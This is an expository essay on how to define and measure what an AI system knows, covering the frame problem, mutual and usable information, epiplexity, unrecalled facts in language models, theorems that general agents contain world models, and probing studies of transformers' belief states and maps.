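The main objection to this is that real tasks don't come with a list of what matters. Someone chose the two states in the clinic's table, ill and well. Suppose 5% of both ill and well patients are allergic to the drug, and giving it to an allergic patient scores −500. A system that knew exactly who was ill would calculate an average score of 98 but actually average 92.1. Also knowing who was allergic would raise its average to 97.1, but the system would calculate no benefit from learning anything more, because its calculation covers only the states in the table.

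Researchers faced a version of this problem when they first tried to write down what a machine would need to know. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted programs to store facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. They considered a program's information adequate to solve a problem if it logically implied that some strategy would work. They treated finding that strategy as a separate problem and set it aside.

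Even small examples needed a surprising number of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* imagines a program that knows that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If somebody paints a red object blue and then carries it into the garden, the program can't deduce that the object is still blue, because nothing it knows rules out that moving an object changes its colour. It needs another sentence saying that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With 50 actions and 200 properties, it could need almost 10,000 sentences about what actions don't change, which is the frame problem in its original form.

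The obvious remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If we had concluded that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, we couldn't withdraw that conclusion by adding that moving it into a pot of paint does change its colour. Logicians have since developed systems that allow such exceptions, and have more or less solved the narrow problem.

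The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, argued that a much deeper problem lay behind it, and illustrated it with a story about three robots. Each needs to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it. The robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon but didn't infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. So its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started on the turning of the wheels, when the bomb explodes. The designers then build a third robot that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, listing the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

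Dennett thought that people face the same problem without noticing it. To make a midnight snack, he has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with a hand that is holding the jar. He also knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. He can't go through all of this one fact at a time, but his behaviour is sensitive to it, because he would act differently if he learned that the plate was dirty or the beer explosive. This sensitivity is close to the decision theorist's idea of relevance.

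The decision theorist's definition wouldn't have helped the robots, because applying it takes the very effort they needed to avoid. To find out whether a fact could change the best action, a system has to work out the best action with and without it. Because facts can matter in combination, it would also have to consider them in groups, and 30 yes-or-no facts already have over a billion combinations. Although the definition isn't a procedure for finding out what is missing, it still works as an account of what relevance is. The allergies were relevant at the clinic whether or not anyone had thought of them.

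Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that philosophers now use the name "frame problem" for several objections that are only superficially related. He has a point, since a system could update its beliefs arbitrarily fast and still have a list of states that left out allergies.

A system can save effort by updating only what an action obviously changes. Computer scientists call this the sleeping-dog strategy. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but doesn't check whether there was a spoon in the cup. This is usually harmless, but roughly the same shortcut can lead a robot that is retrieving its battery from a room to bring out a bomb as well.

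A designer might instead write rules for what is relevant in each kind of situation. Removing the cup matters when the robot is making tea because the robot can now fill it, and when the robot is cleaning the cupboard because it exposes the patch of shelf underneath. Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of artificial intelligence, objected that the robot would first have to recognize which situation it was in. To do that, it would have to pick out the relevant features, which would take another set of rules, and so on without end. The regress may stop in practice, as it does in chess, where the rules of the game determine what can be relevant. It is harder to limit what can be relevant in medicine, where even the price of a bus ticket might affect which prescription is best if the patient has to come back every day for injections.

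Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, concluded that no limit can be set in advance on what could turn out to be relevant. Search engines don't solve this problem. They can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to suspect that bananas and mandolins matter before searching for them.

A more modest reply is that people don't solve the problem either. Doctors and novice chess players miss consequences that they have all the information to work out. Perhaps a system should stop thinking when further thought is unlikely to be worth the time, and accept that it will sometimes miss something. Fodor answered that this leaves open where to stop, which was the original question. He seems right, but the reply does suggest that no working doctor has ever known everything relevant.

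Dreyfus thought the more basic mistake was to assume that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations of the world. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) develops a similar approach that draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this view, an experienced nurse's past experience has already shaped what she notices and how she responds, so she doesn't search a store of facts for the relevant ones. This is plausible for familiar situations. For unfamiliar ones, Dreyfus held that people's background familiarity with the world lets them step back and figure out what is relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he didn't explain how.

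Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a mechanism in which many specialist processes run in parallel, each checking whether its own material is relevant, and a shared workspace combines their contributions. No central process has to go through everything, but each specialist still needs some way to recognize when its material is relevant.

Most of this debate concerned machines that store facts as explicit sentences, which neural networks don't do. Training settles how strongly each feature of a record affects a network's output, so the network has no list of things to ignore. Some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for networks as well, and the allergies in the clinic example suggest how it could. If a network learned to prescribe from records in which nobody had noted allergies or the reactions they caused, it wouldn't have learned to take allergies into account, and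 more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

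## Containing information and being able to use it

Suppose the clinic had recorded its patients' allergies, but only in photographs of handwritten notes, which the network can't read. The network would still prescribe as if nobody had any allergies, even though the information would be in its input and a person could extract it from the same file.

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) raised a more general form of this problem, asking what would have to be physically true of a region within a closed physical system for knowledge to be accumulating there. The system could be, for example, a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. An answer could help people find out whether a robot vacuum cleaner had learned more about its owners' psychology than anyone intended. Questioning the system wouldn't be enough, because it could give misleading answers.

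### Four definitions and their counterexamples

A region can contain knowledge without resembling its surroundings. A sailor's chart resembles the coast, but the same chart saved as a computer file is a pattern of electric charges that looks nothing like a coastline.

Mutual information avoids this difficulty, because it measures how much one thing reveals about another in whatever form. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, finding it takes three yes-or-no questions. If a computer's memory settles where it is, no questions remain, so the memory and the object share three bits of mutual information. In general,

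*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*(*Y*), the entropy, is the uncertainty about *Y* in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *X* is known.

Mutual information is too weak a standard for knowledge, because almost everything has mutual information with its surroundings. The light that enters a computer's camera also strikes the computer's case, where it may knock an electron out of place. A rock orbiting the Earth collects similar traces of human affairs, but nobody would say that it knows about them. A rock also has perfect mutual information with itself, so by this standard it would have perfect self-knowledge.

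The third definition counts only information at a level where a system's behaviour is predictable. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but the computer's next step depends only on whether each cell holds a 0 or a 1. Flint calls this grouping of arrangements a digital abstraction layer. The definition excludes the rock's stray traces but still counts a video recording. By this measure, a vacuum cleaner that only stored video of its owners would know at least as much as one that had used the same video to work out how they think. Working something out from a recording adds no new observations, so it can't increase mutual information with the world.

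In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. The example is a go-kart that watches the track ahead and prepares for a right-hand bend. If someone swapped in a left-hand bend at the last moment, the kart would handle it worse than if it had seen that bend coming. A cruder kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, would do just as badly with or without the swap, even if it had recorded the whole track on a hard drive. Under this definition, the drop in performance after the swap measures how much the kart had learned about the bend.

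The counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate chart of a coast but before anyone uses it. No action depended on the chart, yet knowledge does seem to have accumulated on board. Charlie Steiner suggested in reply to Flint that people count the chart as knowledge because they expect somebody to be able to read charts, whether or not anyone reads this one. That seems right, but it means we can't tell whether the chart contains knowledge without also considering who might read it.

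Another response is to keep mutual information as the basic notion and add to it. On this view the rock does contain knowledge of human affairs, but only for a reader who can examine every particle. Someone handling the rock in the ordinary way would learn roughly what it is made of and where it has cracked. Unlike the rock's traces, the ship's chart would also stay legible if its atoms shifted slightly. One could then add that a system has access to information, relative to some goal, if having that information makes the system better at achieving the goal.

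This approach has to explain what a goal is, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a purely physical definition. A hospital doesn't have this problem, because it already has a task and a way of scoring it. Mutual information also seems hard to do without, because a system can't know about a bend in the track unless something in the system varies with the bend. But some information is inaccessible even to a reader who can see every particle, because extracting it would take too much computation.

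### Logical omniscience

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Anyone who can multiply and divide has all the information needed to find them, but few people could name them as soon as they saw the number.

The standard model of knowledge does not allow for this. Jaakko Hintikka developed it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) using possible worlds, the complete ways things might be that Lewis used to describe his two gods. In Hintikka's model, an agent knows *p* if *p* is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. If *p* logically implies *q*, then *q* is true in every world where *p* is true, so an agent that knows *p* also knows *q*. Every agent in this model is therefore logically omniscient. The equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 is true in every possible world, so every agent knows it, even one with no information.

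Even a much weaker principle is doubtful. It holds that an agent who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, also knows *q*:

(*Kp* ∧ *K*(*p* → *q*)) → *Kq*

Holliday (2012), in *Knowing What Follows*, gives the obvious objection that an agent with limited reasoning ability may know *p* and know that *p* implies *q*, but never put the two together, so it may not even believe *q*.

No bounded system could be logically omniscient, because every proposition has infinitely many consequences. For example, "the patient has pneumonia" implies "the patient has pneumonia or owns one cat", "the patient has pneumonia or owns two cats", and so on. A finite system might still know these consequences dispositionally, if it could produce or confirm each one on request, but some requests would take too long. Dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn finds the factor 83 on the 23rd attempt. For a product of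 two 300-digit primes, the same method would take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer finish in a human lifetime. Church and Turing also proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic, whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

The standard of using all the evidence contains the same idealization. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 100%, so a reasoner whose probabilities exactly matched its evidence would already be certain of the factors of 8,051. Anyone can do the calculation for the clinic, which involves two states and one blood test, but a real system that tracks dozens of facts may have to approximate its belief state.

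One way to repair Hintikka's model is to treat it as a description of what is implicit in an agent's knowledge, and to explain separately what the agent can work out. Another is to add impossible worlds, including some in which 8,051 is prime. An agent that hasn't ruled out those where it is prime doesn't know its factors. But it is hard to decide which impossible worlds to allow. If they include worlds where "it is raining and it is cold" is false although both halves are true, the agent can know each half without knowing the whole, and the model no longer predicts even the simplest inference.

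In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy proposed a test that separates missing information from insufficient computing. In the test, a robot stores its observations as sentences alongside a general theory of its surroundings. It can add only sentences that follow logically from those already stored, and it acts whenever it derives one of the form "I should emit output X now". The theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could achieve the goal through such deductions. It is heuristically inadequate if some program could, but none could do so at a reasonable speed with any representation of the same facts.

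Suppose the robot has to open a safe whose combination is the smaller prime factor of a number on the door. A theory containing the rules of arithmetic is epistemologically adequate whatever the number. The theory is also heuristically adequate if the number is 8,051, but probably not if the number is a 600-digit product of two large primes.

McCarthy allows for any representation of the facts because how a system stores a fact affects how quickly the system can use it. He thought a large system would often need to store the same information in more than one form. A ball player, for example, watches the ball out of habit, which is fast, but he also knows the advice as a sentence, which lets him pass it on. The number 8,051 is also easier to factor when written as 90² − 7², because anyone who remembers some school algebra can see at once that this equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

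### Measuring what a reader can use

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made mutual information depend on the reader. They start with a set *V* of predictors, which are the ways of turning an input into probabilities that are available to a particular reader. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* is then whatever the best predictor in that set leaves:

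*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*y* | *x*) that any predictor *f* in *V* achieves

Here *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true answer *y* after seeing *x*. *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) is the same quantity when the predictor sees an empty input. Usable information, which they call *V*-information, is the difference between the two:

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

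Their example is an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information, in the ordinary sense, with the opponent's plans, but they are useless to the army if it can't decrypt them.

For a smaller version, suppose a hospital sends a one-word diagnosis, "sepsis" or "clear", each equally likely. It uses public-key encryption, in which everybody knows the rule for encrypting but only the recipient has the key for decrypting. Each encrypted message has only one possible original, so it shares one full bit of mutual information with the diagnosis. How much of that bit is usable depends on who reads the message:

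| Reader | Probability given to the true diagnosis | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Has a flawed method that is right 90% of the time | 90% or 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Has neither | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Some widely used codes of this kind depend on the difficulty of factoring. The public rule includes the product of two large primes, and anyone who could find the primes could work out the key.

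The hospital could instead use a one-time pad, which combines each message with a secret random key of the same length. Without the key, the encrypted text has no mutual information with the diagnosis, so no amount of computing would help an eavesdropper. The allergies missing from the clinic's training records were like a message encrypted this way, while the photographed notes are like the public-key message.

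The data processing inequality states that no calculation on *X* alone can increase its mutual information with *Y*. Decrypting the hospital's message leaves its mutual information with the diagnosis at one bit, but raises the usable information from zero to one bit for a reader who can read only plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the two results are compatible because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

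The concept of usable information also accounts for most of Flint's cases. No realistic reader could use the traces in the rock. The vacuum cleaner that infers its owners' psychology from video gains no mutual information, but it makes much more of the information usable for predicting what they will do. Any sailor could use the chart on the ship until the ship sank.

Unlike mutual information, usable information is asymmetric. A child can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051 more easily than factor 8,051 into 83 and 97. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can also be negative for an individual case, when a model would have done better to ignore the input. Inside a network, activations may hold a fact in such a tangled form that, in the terms of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the total information is high but the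 usable information is low.

The definition's weak point is the choice of *V*. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. The formula also takes the best predictor in the set without counting the effort of finding it. The function that decrypts the hospital's messages is short and fast once somebody has the key, so a set of all short, fast programs would include it, and the messages would count as readable by everyone. Users of the measure therefore have to decide which predictors a given reader could realistically find.

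### What a bounded learner can get from data

The clinic's network has to learn its predictors from data, so it also matters how much a learner with limited computing can learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of this. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the program *P* that minimizes

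|*P*| + the average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, the structure a learner with that time limit can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to that learner.

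A string that repeats 01 has little entropy and little epiplexity. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign each bit equal odds of being 0 or 1. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, the ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. But to an observer with limited time and no seed, the output has close to a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. This result assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

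On this measure, computation can create information. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play better than any human from only the rules of the game and a training procedure, both short. By the older measures it learned almost nothing, because a short description already determined the result. Finzi and colleagues object that a player with limited time can do much more with the trained network than with the rules. Their apparent disagreement with *Data Checklist* about whether processing creates information is mostly about which quantity to call information. Neither side claims that computation can reveal a patient's unrecorded allergy.

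Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and plotting its prediction error as it learns. The area between that curve and the final error roughly estimates how much structure the network has absorbed. They report that higher epiplexity is associated with better performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, which may help explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. But epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so a large archive of chess games could have high epiplexity even if a network trained on it learned nothing about allergies.

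### Stored facts that language models fail to produce

A language model's parameters can hold facts that the model can't readily use. Gekhman and colleagues found right answers that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts. To measure the general size of this gap, they took pairs of one right and one wrong answer to each question and counted how often the right one ranked higher. Across three models, ranking answers with a classifier that read the activations scored on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than ranking them by the models' output probabilities.

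Choosing between answers is easier than finding one, just as checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051. The classifier had also learned from labelled answers, so its success doesn't show that the model itself could have used the information. The same is true of the classifier trained on Qwen's activations.

Some failures involve very simple inferences. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they generally couldn't answer questions that ran from B to A. GPT-4, then a leading model, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The celebrity test is weaker evidence, because far more is written about Tom Cruise than about his mother. The invented facts avoid this problem because the researchers controlled what the models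 had read about them. Models could usually reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference.

Golovneva and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by also training models on text in reverse order, while keeping names intact. But when Calderon and colleagues tested much stronger models in 2026, they found that reversed questions were still disproportionately hard to answer from memory. They also found that letting a model reason before it answered recovered a substantial share of the facts it had stored but failed to recall.

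A network runs each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of computation to find a fact. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more, and each step becomes input for the next. A model that couldn't factor 8,051 immediately might do it by writing out the 23 divisions. More computation doesn't always help. The 1,000 attempts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment used a great deal of it, but each attempt started from scratch.

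"Everything the model knows" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how long the model may run, how much it may write before answering, how many attempts it gets, and which tools it may use. Without any such limits, any program that can do long division would know the prime factors of every number. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would not know many of the Wikipedia facts they had stored if they were allowed only one immediate answer. An emergency department that needs a drug warning within ten seconds should test the model with a ten-second limit, even if it would find the drug interaction when left to run overnight.

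## What successful performance shows about a system's knowledge

Hospitals mostly judge a model by its results, because few people can interpret a network's activations. But good results don't always require much knowledge. If a disease affects one patient in a million, a system that answers "no" for every patient will almost never be wrong. Success shows that a system has a piece of information only if the system could not have succeeded without that information.

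*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a world model, and that someone who sees only the agent's choices can reconstruct it. For such agents, the paper rejects the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent machines may not need internal models, because the world is its own best model. On his view, a robot that keeps looking around and reacting has little need to predict anything.

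Zhu points out that researchers use the term "world model" for many different things. In this theorem it means a set of estimated transition probabilities. The transition probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that the environment moves to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

### The setting of the theorem

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent, such as a robot that carries supplies around a hospital, always sees the complete state of its environment. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The last condition fails in medicine, because no treatment can bring a patient back from death.

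The theorem treats an agent as a policy, a rule that chooses the next action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the pharmacy and then to room 4. It can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

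The failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent must achieve every goal up to depth *n* at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent can find an engineer only half the time, a success rate of 45% is enough.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof relies on goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a stiff door in the hospital opens on 30% of pushes. The robot achieves its goal if it turns left and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than *k* times in ten pushes. The turn doesn't affect the door and only commits the robot to one outcome, so the robot should choose the more likely one.

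| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

Someone who knows nothing about the door can give the robot this goal with each value of *k* from 0 to 10 and write down only which way the robot turns. It switches from right to left at *k* = 3, so the door must open on roughly three pushes in ten.

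The failure rate limits how far the switch can move. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot may choose the worse outcome only if that outcome is at least 90% as likely as the better one. None of the pairs in the table is that close, so the robot has to get them all right. With a failure rate of 0.5 it could get *k* = 2 or *k* = 3 wrong, and the switch could come one step too early or too late.

Longer sequences of pushes make the goals deeper and the estimate more precise. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate of any transition probability *P* satisfies

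|*estimate* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 11 is √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. At depth 101 the bound is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need goals of depth 901 to give the same bound. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its environment if its goals are deep enough and it achieves each of them a tenth as often as the best agent could.

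No real agent is likely to meet this standard for every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is encouraging, although the environment had very few states.

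### One-step goals and rare events

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved that no other formula based on the agent's choices could give one either. An agent can do as well as possible on every goal that it must achieve with its next action, while its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

An agent with one-step goals only has to rank its actions. If the robot has one chance to get through either of two doors and chooses the door to the ward, its choice shows at most that this door opens no less often than the other. The doors could open 90% and 80% of the time, or 2% and 1%. Goals with repeated pushes reveal more because they compare how often the door opens with a fixed number, such as three openings in ten.

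An agent with long-term goals may also have learned nothing about rare events. If a drug reaction occurs in one patient in 1,000, the theorem's error bound at a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the reaction's probability. A system could therefore meet the theorem's standard and still treat the reaction as impossible. At that failure rate, the bound falls below the reaction's probability only at depths over 2,200.

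The theorem also counts all failures equally, although some failures in medicine are worse than others. An agent that ignores a rare fatal reaction achieves its goals almost as often as one that takes it into account. A high success rate in the clinic, where giving the drug to an allergic patient scored −500, would therefore be weak evidence that the system knew about allergies.

### Causes and hidden states

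A system can predict the results of its own actions without knowing every cause. Suppose a patient's oxygen level drops and an alarm sounds within the same time step, and none of the system's actions affects only one of them. The system can predict both perfectly without knowing which causes the other. If an electrician then disconnects the alarm, a system that treated the alarm as the cause of the drop would predict that the patient's oxygen level will stay up.

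Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already shown that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Together the two results imply that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. So a model that did well on every goal doctors set at one hospital might lack knowledge it would need at another.

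The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, which no doctor does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random. Its result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two outcomes would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so a higher failure rate would not show that the agent knows anything.

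Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of the extension. Suppose the supply robot is blind, so that every place in the hospital seems the same to it. The theorem still applies, because a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and the first turn is the only choice that requires any information. The robot can achieve its goal without ever knowing it has. If its goals were about what it observed, it could do as well as possible while knowing nothing about the building. The result for hidden states therefore depends on scoring the agent by facts it can't check.

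*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. The system bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two patients have the same temperature this morning, but their histories give one an 80% chance of the fever returning and the other a 20% chance. A system that uses only this morning's temperature must treat them alike, so it wins half its bets on average, however it bets. A system that remembers their histories can win 80%. If a system wins clearly more than half of such bets, its memory must distinguish between the patients.

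Even perfect betting doesn't reveal exactly how likely a system thinks an outcome is. A system that bets on the fever returning may think the chance is 60% or 95%. Nayebi shows that varying the odds solves this, for example by letting the system choose between winning if the fever returns and winning a lottery with a 70% chance. The lottery chance at which the system switches to the lottery reveals its probability, much as the robot's turns did with the door.

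### Belief states in small transformers

These theorems concern what an outsider can infer from an agent's choices. Shai and colleagues instead looked inside trained networks and found direct evidence of belief states in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained each network only to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

One of their sources, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each state usually emits its own letter but sometimes emits the others, so an observer is never certain of the state. Suppose the source stays in its state 70% of the time, and each state emits its own letter 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. After a single A, an ideal observer gives the three states probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. These become 32%, 51% and 17% if the next letter is B, or 73%, 13% and 13% if it is another A.

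Each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each hidden state. A new letter shrinks a copy of all the earlier points towards one corner, so the points form a fractal, a pattern whose small parts resemble the whole. Finding the fractal was a demanding test because a network was unlikely to contain such an intricate shape by accident.

At each position in a sequence, the network's last layer produced 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map (fixed weighted sums of these numbers plus constants) to approximate the ideal observer's three probabilities as closely as possible. The map's outputs closely matched the fractal. A map fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on new sequences, and the fractal emerged gradually during training.

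A map with so many adjustable weights might produce a fractal from anything. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues kept the same belief states but shuffled which sequence each belonged to. The best linear map then put every point at the centre of the triangle. Since a linear map can only weight and add its inputs, the network must have done most of the computation that forms the belief states.

They also used a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit, as in the zero-one-random process. The network still represented these states differently. The distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with only 0.31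 for next-bit predictions.

To find all 36 states, the researchers had to combine activations from every layer, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between them. This makes sense, since the last layer only has to produce the next prediction. A researcher who examined only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the network had never tracked the state.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a single-layer transformer does this. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one letter at a time, but a transformer processes the whole sequence in parallel. The network in the paper instead added a separate correction for each earlier letter, with less weight on older ones. For a source with the settings in the example above, each letter had about 55% of the weight of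 the letter after it. The sum was an approximation, which a later stage of the network brought close to the true belief states.

Piotrowski and colleagues expect something similar in large language models, but they tested only small ones, so their experiments leave open whether large models have belief states of this kind. Their method is hard to apply to ordinary text because it requires the correct belief state for every input, and nobody can list the hidden states behind a newspaper article.

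### Good directions from an incoherent map

A system can also predict well without tracking the state at all. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

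In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers had learned the street map of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of turns. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on routes that wandered randomly, without giving any of them a map.

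All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and at least 96% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, even for pairs of places it hadn't seen together. A classifier could also identify the current intersection from each model's activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated equivalent situations alike. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, the same routes are open to both. On a scale where 1 means always recognizing this, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-wandering model 0.50. In a separate test, GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle about where three people were sitting, but scored only 0.21 at treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Newer models may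 well do better.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. These maps included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others like flyovers. Occasional errors can't fully explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

Forced detours exposed the models' weaknesses. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal turns chosen at random, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%.

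The model trained on random wandering performed far better, with 97% of its routes still valid when half its turns were replaced. The map drawn from its directions was also incoherent, so a bad map doesn't always lead to failure under detours. The detours probably caused few failures because the model's training routes already included all sorts of odd sequences of streets.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

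In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts the paths of planets has learned Newton's physics. Kepler could predict those paths very accurately by fitting ellipses to them. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Accurate predictions of positions alone can't show whether a model has learned Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law.

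After training on ten million simulated solar systems, the transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further on a new task, stating the force on a planet. Any learner with only a few examples has to extrapolate, and they reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's physics should do so in line with that physics.

The model did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers used software to find the formula that best matched the model's answers, and got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Some of the formulas didn't include the distance from the sun. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

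This comparison may be a little unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force on it depends directly on that mass. The transformer therefore had little chance to learn about one of the quantities that the comparison model was given.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the original experiment presented the data. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

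Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given a long history of positions, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. They report that when they gave it only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. This is consistent with the physics, because the last two positions and the force are roughly enough to calculate the next position, whereas fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the orbit.

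The original result shows that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without having learned the law of gravity, but it doesn't show that transformers can't learn that law.

### What the tests covered

The taxi results don't contradict the theorem. On a street map, every legal turn leads to one particular place, so each transition probability is 0 or 1, and the theorem's error bound is zero at any depth above one. An agent that met the theorem's conditions in Manhattan would reveal the exact street map through its choices.

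The taxi models didn't meet those conditions. They accepted only a start and a destination as input, so nobody could give them a goal such as passing the same corner three times before driving home. The test of whether each turn was legal is even weaker, because it resembles a series of one-step goals. The theorem doesn't apply to the orbit model, because that model had no actions to choose.

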